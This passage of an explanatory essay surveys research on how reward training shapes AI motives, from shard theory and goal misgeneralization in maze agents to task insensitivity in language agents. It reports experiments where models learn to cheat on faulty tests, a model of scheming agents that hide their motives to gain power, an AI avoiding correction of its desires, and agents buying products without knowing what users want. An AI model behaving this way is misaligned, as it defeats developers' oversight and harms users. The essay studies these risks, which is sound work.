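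Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. Cheating on programming tests is weak evidence either way, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without having the score as its goal.

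Within months, Turner corrected another part of the argument, the essay's original claim that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before the reward. In November 2022 Turner wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Making a rewarded action more likely could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the action. Shard theory's first step may therefore be only approximately right for neural networks.

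### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

If training strengthens the thinking behind an answer, rewarding only good answers may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems and some tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required.

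The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and said it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated 28% of the time. They then collected up to ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest solutions, using another model as a judge and checking many by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and its final code. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the original instructions still in the prompt, and another copy with the encouragement to cheat removed.

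The copy trained with the original instructions cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind, but the copy trained without them cheated more than before, even though all its training examples ended in honest solutions.

The reasoning in the examples seems to explain this. About half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a special condition to get around the wrong answers, then decided to write the correct function first. Thoughts like these are a natural response to the original instructions, but when the prompt leaves those instructions out, the model can learn to reproduce the examples only by becoming more inclined to think about tests unprompted.

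The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the encouragement than after training with it. A hidden signal that only copies of GPT-4o-mini could pick up would not explain this.

Turner considers the result a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. It is good evidence that training on equally honest answers can have different effects, depending on the reasoning that comes with them. But the model was also trained to produce that reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that training strengthens the network's internal computations. To test that, the researchers would need to train on the final code alone. They agreed this comparison would be valuable but had not run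 it. They also used supervised fine-tuning, without any reward, and found the effect in only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They don't think the effect explains why leading models cheat.

The cheating could be a habit or a goal. The model may have become more likely to notice tests and respond to them by rote, or it may have come to value passing them. The researchers did not make passing worthless to see whether the cheating would stop, so the result fits both explanations.

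### Three kinds of motive that fit the same training

Another way to predict an AI's motives is to ask which ones would survive training, as Mallen and Shlegeris do in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, patterns of computation affect what an AI does, and a pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. They call a pattern a motivation if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to some result.

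The proposal's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a network that rates its answers. A motive does well in training if pursuing it raises this reward. Wanting to pass only the valid tests isn't the best motive by this standard, because the agent could earn more by also passing the faulty tests and getting a higher score from the reward model.

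Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent might want the log files to show a high reward. If it can't edit the files, it has to solve tasks well, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit them, it may do that instead and receive no reward, because the training procedure doesn't take its rewards from the logs.

Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive that could all earn the highest possible reward.

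| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or continued influence over the AI's behavior | The agent directly pursues reward or something closely tied to it | It probably keeps doing whatever training would reward |
| Long-term scheming | The agent needs to get through training to gain power for some later aim | It tries to gain long-term power |
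| A patchwork of situational motives | Each motive leads to high reward in the situations where it applies | It depends heavily on which motives the agent has |

A scheming agent might ultimately want to make as many paperclips as possible. During training, the best way to do that is to write the code that earns the most reward, so that developers deploy the agent. A reward-seeker would write the same code, and so would an agent with one motive for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model. Since the reward depends only on the code, training can't favor one of these agents over the others.

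Developers could distinguish some of these motives by openly offering high reward for harmful behavior. An agent that wants reward would accept, even knowing that the developers would then retrain it. An agent that wants to keep its influence would refuse in order to hide its motives.

A motive in the patchwork may affect behavior only in certain situations for two reasons. The agent may always care about passing faulty tests but be able to act on this only when it encounters them, much as Bouton's rats probably wanted pellets even when the tone was off. Or it may care about passing them only in some contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris note that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that occasionally schemes to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to remain harmless in others, may care about both all the time.

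Like shard theory, the model doesn't predict whether a patchwork would consist of habits or goals. It defines motivation broadly enough to include favoring an action for its own sake in a particular situation. Mallen and Shlegeris see this breadth as an advantage because they can describe rote and goal-directed behavior in the same terms, even within one AI.

### Would varied training get rid of the patchwork?

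The main argument against a patchwork of motives is that it does badly in new situations. An agent has no specific motive for an unfamiliar kind of task, but it may be able to work out what would earn reward. If it does so and succeeds, training strengthens the general motive of seeking reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn. A model could memorize each text separately, but general patterns help it predict many texts, so training strengthens them more.

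Suppose an agent has 10,000 training episodes, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A rule that works for only one kind of task can gain strength from at most 100 episodes, while a general motive could gain strength from all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* (2026) explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, and enough variety can make this happen even if the agent is initially very unlikely to reason about reward. As a comment on *Physics of RL* notes, this works only if strengthening reward-seeking on one task also strengthens it on others. Turner had already allowed in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on many different tasks might favor thinking about reward, but added that it would also favor agents that simply care about doing those tasks.

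The reply is that rewards may vary little even when tasks vary a lot. A developer might use the same reward model and the same kind of automatic test for thousands of tasks. An agent could then do very well with two motives, one for scoring well on the reward model and one for passing tests. In the example above, about 5,000 episodes could strengthen each motive, so the general motive would have only a small advantage.

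Narrow rules are also quick, because the agent doesn't have to work out what would earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think such rules may also be more reliable, since an agent that reasons about its situation can reason badly. For example, a schemer might mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal itself.

An agent with a general motive could still use quick rules most of the time and override them when necessary. In familiar situations, it would behave just like an agent with separate motives tied to different situations. A researcher could tell the two agents apart only where following a rule would work against the general motive.

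Training also stops well before an agent earns the highest possible reward. An agent that gets caught the first few times it tries a cheat may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns. A language model's first strategies come largely from the text it learned to predict before reinforcement learning.

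The argument from variety seems strongest for AIs that already understand how graders work, because only they can apply a general motive of pleasing the grader to a new kind of task. It is much weaker for a small network that was trained only on mazes and can't represent a grader.

### People learn what to want in other ways too

Shard theory began as a theory of people, but things other than reward also change what people want. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and then wants it less, without having eaten it or felt any bad effects. People also pick up many of their aims from parents, friends and the wider culture.

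A defender of shard theory could say that the donut shard is as strong as ever, and that reading about the calories activated a health shard that bids against it. If so, the donut should become just as tempting again once the person stops thinking about their health. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open where the health shard came from, since many people want to avoid illnesses they have only heard about.

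The *Shard Theory* overview acknowledges a related gap. People get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event. The inborn reward circuits can't be responsible, because they don't learn about the world as a person ages. The overview suggests that people may train themselves by choosing what to think about, but says the theory lacks a good explanation.

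Another objection is that future AI systems may reflect on their motives and change them. An agent that noticed its motives conflicted might replace them all with one consistent goal. Mallen has since written that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main source of an AI's motives. Mallen also expects something like culture to matter once AIs can remember more and communicate with one another.

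Shard theorists reply that an agent's existing motives would guide the reflection. The overview gives the example of a student who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a prestigious law school for fear it would make them worse. Most people avoid heroin for similar reasons. Shards might also converge on a common policy that satisfies each in its own situations, though this would leave open what the agent should do elsewhere.

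If that is right, an AI's patchwork of motives might be temporary, but its final goal would still depend on the patchwork it started with. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* says this part of the theory goes far beyond the evidence.

### When should desires stop changing?

How closely an agent's motives match its reward also depends on how long training keeps changing those motives. Byrnes considers this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) for a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as the brain does, with one process for beliefs and another for desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while finding a new activity very pleasant gives them a new desire. New beliefs can still change what a person does by changing what the person expects an action to lead to.

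The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match its reward, including any mistakes in how the developers defined it. If human feedback is part of the reward, a powerful AI might learn to force people to give good feedback. Byrnes thinks stopping the process after a set time would be too crude to prevent this, because the AI could pick up a bad desire from the first update. Developers could instead block only certain changes, but the AI's desires might then depend on what it happened to experience first. It might also have desires based on vague concepts such as "human flourishing", which it could apply very badly in situations nobody had foreseen.

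An AI might avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as Byrnes has never smoked, to avoid developing a desire for cigarettes. This would help developers who liked the AI's current desires but hinder those who were trying to correct them.

Byrnes thinks human compassion avoids some of these problems because the brain updates it selectively. People learn to care about others when others are physically present. When nobody is there, the learning pauses, but the compassion remains active. Most people therefore don't learn to betray absent friends, even though they could often get away with it. If this is right, a motive can form in one kind of situation and operate in many others. Knowing where an AI received its rewards would then not be enough to tell where its motives will be active.

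Pausing the updates could also make an AI less capable. Byrnes compares habits to stored results of regular planning and thinks learning them requires desires to keep changing. Developers could let these changes continue but keep the new desires too weak to outweigh the ones that make the AI safe. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to choose which desires to protect.

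## Maze agents choosing between objects they were trained to reach

Small agents that play simple games are useful for studying how reward forms motives, because researchers can train hundreds of them with little compute and test each one in situations it never met in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to show experimentally that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this *goal misgeneralization*.

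### Running past the coin

The researchers' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

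In every training level, running to the end had earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals. The failure became much less common when the coin was instead put in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of it.

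Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimate was highest when the agent was next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and every time it ran straight through and kept going, away from where the critic's estimate was highest.

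So the agent's cached value was for one thing, but its policy did another. This makes running right look more like a practiced response than a way of getting somewhere valuable. But a policy of this kind doesn't use the critic to choose moves, so it could still have had a separate aim, such as getting as far right as possible.

In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training hadn't revealed this. With about 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests and behaves almost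 like one that values only chests. The difference becomes clear with 10 keys and 3 chests, when the agent that values keys makes detours to collect them.

The spare keys are the closest thing in these games to an outcome that has lost its value. However, the agent may never have learned that keys are useful only for opening chests, and an animal that doesn't know what its action is for can fail a devaluation test without having a habit.

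### Between the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 block for the second, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network trained with the 5×5 block. When the cheese was outside that block, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

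In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore have been right 71.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a statistical model that used three distances. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line.

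The mouse could always get the cheese, unlike Bouton's rats, which couldn't get food when the tone was off, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain why it sometimes ignored the cheese. A single, stable set of preferences might explain it, because an agent that always valued both the cheese and the corner, and preferred whichever was closer, would also take nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese.

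Mini and colleagues answer that such an agent's choice should depend only on the number of steps, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. They found that straight-line distance also helped predict the mouse's choice, even after accounting for steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and that the network has several context-dependent goals. This is a good argument, but the evidence is thin. The two distances were strongly correlated, leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the researchers were less confident that it influenced the choice than that steps did.

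The training history makes their reading more plausible. A mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, which could be in any open square of the block. Training therefore rewarded heading for the corner from far away and for the cheese from close up, and shard theory predicts that two situational motives would form this way. The networks trained with the cheese in a single square or a 2×2 block never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 area.

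The researchers also looked for these motives inside the network, which represents the maze as a stack of grids called *channels*. Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, and activity in 11 of them marked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

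Changing one of 32,768 numbers inside the network often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to a chosen spot. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and its activity without it. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse further into the corner, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined. The attractions to the cheese and the corner therefore seem to be at least partly separate. Neither edit worked in reverse. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more attracted to cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

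None of these edits made the cheese worthless. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A rat that can't see a lever won't press it, whether it presses out of habit or because it wants food. A later analysis, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the network's mistakes may come from particular channels that don't work reliably in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the mouse may sometimes go to the corner because the network hasn't registered the cheese properly, even though the mouse's motive hasn't changed.

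### What the agent sees in a yellow line

Location can't explain every case. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line whose location changed each time, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the agent had learned to seek yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think an agent's preference depended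 on which values it had learned to use.

These agents were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they saw. An agent's preference for one object over another may therefore depend on a detail of how it detects the object it was trained to find. But how strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so this explanation is incomplete.

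### Scoring what agents prefer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through small mazes with random walls, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for every other move. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, coloured black, red or blue, which makes 12 combinations.

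The researchers trained one agent on each object. They then trained copies of each agent a second time, with one of the eight red or black objects as the goal, which produced another 96 agents. They trained others with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

For the test, the researchers added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first. The agents trained without distractors had seen only one object at a time, so they had not been trained to choose between two.

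Brown and Young scored the preferences with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Each object is like a player, and it wins a game when the agent chooses it. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the two objects' scores. If A is 200 points ahead, for example, the agent should choose it about 76% of the time. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores.

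To test whether the choices were consistent, the researchers calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, so an agent's choices in unfamiliar pairs mostly follow a ranking. Because the scores came from the same agent's other choices, this result doesn't measure how well training predicts that ranking.

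Shape generally influenced choices more than color, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought out crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought out red objects. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue objects and to diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

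This persistence resembles a habit that outlasts its reward, but training without distractors gave the agent no evidence that the blue diamond had lost its value. The old goal was absent from those mazes, so the agent never reached it without being rewarded. A rat moved to a cage without a lever would also have good reason to start pressing again when it returned to its old cage.

### An old feature that blocks a new one

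The two training stages interacted when their goals shared a feature. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross. The first agent became more attracted to red instead. So when the two goals shared a feature, the order of training could matter a lot, and a cross often had much less influence as the second goal than as the first.

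A likely reason is that the agent was already going to red objects. When the goal became a red cross, the agent reached it because it was red and had little more to gain by learning its shape. Agents usually did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some whose new goal had a familiar feature did not.

Brown and Young mention the related effect that neural networks can become worse at learning anything new as training goes on. That can't fully explain the result, because all the agents they compared had been through an earlier stage, and the new feature did worse specifically when the other feature was already familiar.

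Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. *Selectivity in associative learning* describes the original experiment by Leon Kamin, who repeatedly played rats a noise followed by a shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light, although a shock followed it every time, because the noise already predicted the shock.

The best-known explanation comes from Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. In a simplified form of their model, every cue that is present changes by

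V ← V + α(λ − ΣV)

*V* is how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, *α* is the learning rate, *λ* is the strongest prediction the outcome can support, and *ΣV* is the combined prediction of all the cues present. The rule is like the one for a cached value, except that the cues share one prediction error. If the noise already predicts the shock fully, the error is zero and the light gains no predictive strength.

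Psychologists disagree about how reliable blocking is in animals. According to *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. Soto replied that many of those experiments used cues of the same kind, such as two visual cues, for which newer theories predict little or no blocking. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, also blames the choice of cues, along with repeated testing and the use of a single control procedure. The dispute is a reason not to expect blocking in every network, though it doesn't cast doubt on the maze results, which Brown and Young measured directly. Color and shape are both visual cues, so the maze agents don't follow the pattern Soto describes.

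### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's prediction method has much in common with Rescorla and Wagner's model. It gives each color and shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. It then simulates the agent's training by raising the values until the goal object reaches a target. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, each of the goal's two features gains

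(T − v) / 2

where *T* is the target and *v* is the object's value before training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target is 1 and every feature starts at 0. Training an agent on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 to the agent because of its color. If the red cross becomes the goal, red and cross split the remaining 0.5, gaining 0.25 each. The table compares this agent with two others.

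| Simulated training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Earlier training on a red diamond halves what the agent learns about crosses, while earlier training on a blue diamond makes no difference. If the agent in the second row chose between a green cross and a green diamond, it would lean toward the diamond, even though its most recent goal was a cross. Blocking is only partial here because the agent learned about red and diamond together. If it had first learned about red alone, as Kamin's rats did with the noise, red would have reached 1 and the cross would have gained nothing.

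The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Excluding near-ties, it predicted the right object in 87.7% of pairs. When Brown and Young ignored attempts in which an agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0%.

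By this stricter measure, a version that used only the last stage of training was right 71.7% of the time, so earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 78.6%, almost as high as the full method. Order can make a large difference for goals that share a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation. In a harder test, the researchers adjusted the method using only agents with one stage of training, and it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried.

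All the agents had the same kind of network and learned in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that another seed can reverse a preference. Patterns across many agents are therefore more trustworthy than any one agent's preferences.

### Attraction to a feature or pursuit of an outcome

An agent that chooses consistently between objects may be pursuing something it values, or it may be moving toward whatever has the most red in it or looks most like a cross. Either tendency would produce a stable ranking and persist after a change of goal if the new training did nothing to weaken it.

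The agents reached objects in mazes they had never seen, so they weren't repeating a fixed sequence of moves. But they may still have been responding to how the objects looked, as the pigeons may have been when they pecked a lit key even though pecking it lost them food.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't separate habits from goal-directed behavior either. Langosco and colleagues count behavior as goal-directed if pursuit of some goal explains it better than an arbitrary policy does. An agent in a simple grid easily passed this test by reliably going to its goal's former location. The definition separates competent from incompetent behavior, but it doesn't require the agent to stop when the outcome loses its value.

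Brown and Young's method works well without representing outcomes. It assigns values to colors and shapes. Like cached values, these change only when the agent trains on an object, so if reaching a red cross stopped earning points, the method would predict no change in the agent's choices until it trained again. The method's success fits the idea that visible features attract the agents. But agents that pursued outcomes would have made similar choices, because no object lost its value between training and the test.

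### The missing experiment

Researchers can run a devaluation test on rats in a maze, as Goodman explains. The nearest equivalent for an artificial agent is a simulation in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), where the reward at the left exit of a T-shaped maze dropped to zero. But the agent kept learning during the change, so it could learn from experience that the left exit no longer gave a reward. It also had a separate, built-in system that chose its goals from the best-rewarded places in its memory. The simulation shows how an agent with this design would behave, but not whether reward training would make an ordinary network sensitive to value.

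A devaluation test for Brown and Young's agents would need outcomes that are separate from the objects. At present, the agent gets its points on touching the red cross, so the cross is both the cue and the outcome. The experiment could go like this:

1. The agent learns that reaching a red cross opens a room with food in it, and that reaching a blue ring opens a room with water. It gets points only when it consumes the food or water.
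2. The researchers make two copies of the agent and put them in the rooms without any crosses or rings. For one copy, food now costs points. For the other, water does.
3. They check that each copy has learned to refuse the devalued item.
4. They freeze the weights and put both copies in mazes with a cross and a ring. Each trial ends when the agent reaches an object, before any room opens.

If the copy that refuses food now favors the ring, and the copy that refuses water favors the cross, their choices depend on what the objects lead to. If both copies choose as they did before, the objects themselves probably attract them. Comparing the two copies would also show whether the extra training had just disrupted their behavior generally.

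A simple network might fail this test because it has no way to connect what it learned in the food room with a choice in the maze. To make a failure more informative, the researchers could include networks with a memory and train them, much like the network in the two-step task, on many other objects whose outcomes kept changing in value. They would have to leave the cross and the ring out of that training, because otherwise an agent could learn a separate response for each combination of object and value and pass without working anything out.

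The researchers could then repeat the test after short and long training to see whether practice makes the choices less sensitive to value. They could also run it in mazes with familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds to tell a context-dependent goal from a general one.

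## Language agents whose task is changed midway

A *language agent* is a language model that works by choosing one action after another. Its goal is usually in its prompt, so a researcher can change the goal by editing a sentence, whereas an agent that learns its goal only from reward needs more training before an outcome can lose its value. *Task replacement* gives a language agent a new task and leaves the rest of its context unchanged. The agent's next action should change if it depends on the task, but stay the same if the surrounding text is enough to trigger it.

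*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind in three text-based environments. The agent moves objects around a house in ALFWorld, carries out school science experiments in ScienceWorld, and buys products from a simulated online shop in WebShop.

### Acting without a task

The first test removed the task. The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of real runs and replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the task. The researchers asked it to think, then either act or ask the user a question. Each of five models responded ten times at each moment.

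The researchers also sorted most of the moments into two groups. In the first, the context suggested a next step, such as when the agent had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe. In the second, the agent still had to make a choice, such as where to take the phone. The table gives the share of responses in which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted without asking for the task.

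| Environment | All moments | Context suggested a next step | A choice was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, acted in more than 90% of its responses in all three environments.

Acting can be reasonable even when the task is missing. An agent that carried a phone to a safe probably did so as part of that task, so the history is evidence of what the task was. Opening the safe is a reasonable guess and is easy to undo.

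Buying something without knowing what the user wants is harder to excuse. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal had not been stated. It had just selected grey on a page for curtains, so it assumed the user wanted grey and bought them. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that requirements were missing but acted anyway. A second model, acting as judge, concluded that all 920 actions depended on the missing details.

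Guessing also led to failures. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues ran complete episodes with damaged tasks, such as a sorting rule that no longer specified which box to use for which result. The agents could ask for the full task, but in 82.2% of episodes they asked nothing. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84% to 52%. It failed 62 episodes that it had completed with the full task, and in 59 of them it never asked.

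### Keeping the old action under a new task

An agent with no task has to guess, but an agent with a complete new task does not. For their second test, Liu and colleagues took 458 moments from recorded runs and wrote a new task for each one that made the recorded next action wrong. They checked that an agent could still complete the new task from that point. Their measure of persistence is

persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action / all responses

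Suppose the recorded action on a product page is to select blue, and the new task is to select red. The agent responds five times: it selects blue twice and red twice, and one response is unreadable. Its persistence is 2/5, or 40%.

The researchers tracked persistence while they fine-tuned seven open models on recorded runs. Every training prompt contained the correct task. The table shows persistence for five of the models before fine-tuning and after 800 updates, with a separate training run for each model in each environment.

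| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop.

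Some of the increase may reflect only growing familiarity with the environments, since an untrained model might rarely choose the recorded action under any task. But most of the increase usually came after the first 20 updates. In ALFWorld, for example, Ministral-8B rose from 6% to 14% during those updates and later reached 55%.

A more serious problem is that the measure has no equivalent of the control rats that still like the pellets. Training is supposed to make the recorded action more likely under the original task. Suppose that, under the original task, a model chose the recorded action 20% of the time before training and 90% afterward (these two figures are invented), while persistence under the new task rose from 1% to 14%. The gap between the two tasks would have grown from 19 points to 76. By the standard of a devaluation experiment, the model would have become more sensitive to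 its task, even though it made this mistake more often.

The new task still had a lot of influence. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, its persistence in WebShop rose from 7.4% to 11.4%. Yet 78% of its WebShop responses matched an action the researchers had verified as a good next step for the new task. In ALFWorld only 13% did, but an agent there often has several good next steps and the researchers counted just one.

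### Less attention to the task

Liu and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. They ran the same prompts and responses through each model at every stage of training and averaged the attention from the response to each piece of the task description. Overall, this average fell during fine-tuning, while attention to the current observation rose.

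A model computes attention in many separate units, called heads. In 20 of the 21 combinations, most heads gave the task less weight at the end of training than at the start.

Lower attention to the task description doesn't prove that the task mattered less. Later text can carry information about the task, so a model can use that information without attending to the description directly. Liu and colleagues make this point, which is why they also tested the models' behavior.

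Nearly all of this training was imitation of recorded runs. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with 200 updates in each environment. Persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Attention to the task fell in all three. These results are the study's most direct evidence that reward can make a language agent more likely to repeat an unsuitable action, but they come from one small model. Oddly, the largest increase was in WebShop, where imitation had slightly reduced this model's persistence.

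### The right task and the wrong move

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began by restating the task, to test whether an agent persists because it has lost track of what it is supposed to do. Persistence still rose between the 20th update and the 800th, and attention to the task fell.

In one ALFWorld case, the new task was to "put two cellphone in safe". The agent was standing at a drawer, holding a phone. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, as the agent in the recorded run had done. The researchers confirmed that going to the safe instead would have started a seven-step solution.

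This is the behavior in the study that looks most like a habit. Some of the patients in the human devaluation experiments persisted because they didn't know which response produced which outcome, whereas the agent had just written down what it was meant to achieve. But it had been trained to begin every response by copying out the task, so the restatement may have been as automatic as the move.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

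Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on a model to consult the task. If the agent in a demonstration has chosen a size and a color, the next action is probably to buy. A model can predict this action by checking the product against the task or by continuing the familiar sequence, and both methods fit the demonstration equally well.

Their remedy makes the two methods score differently. It uses the *negative log-likelihood*, a number that is higher the less likely a model considers a response. For each demonstration, they calculate this number once with the original task and once with a similar but different task, leaving the history and the response unchanged. They then take the ratio:

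ρ = L(different task) / L(original task)

If the task matters to the model, the response should be less likely under the different task, and ρ should be above 1. The remedy, called TPNLL (task-perturbed negative log-likelihood), adds a penalty when the ratio falls below its value before fine-tuning, ρ₀:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

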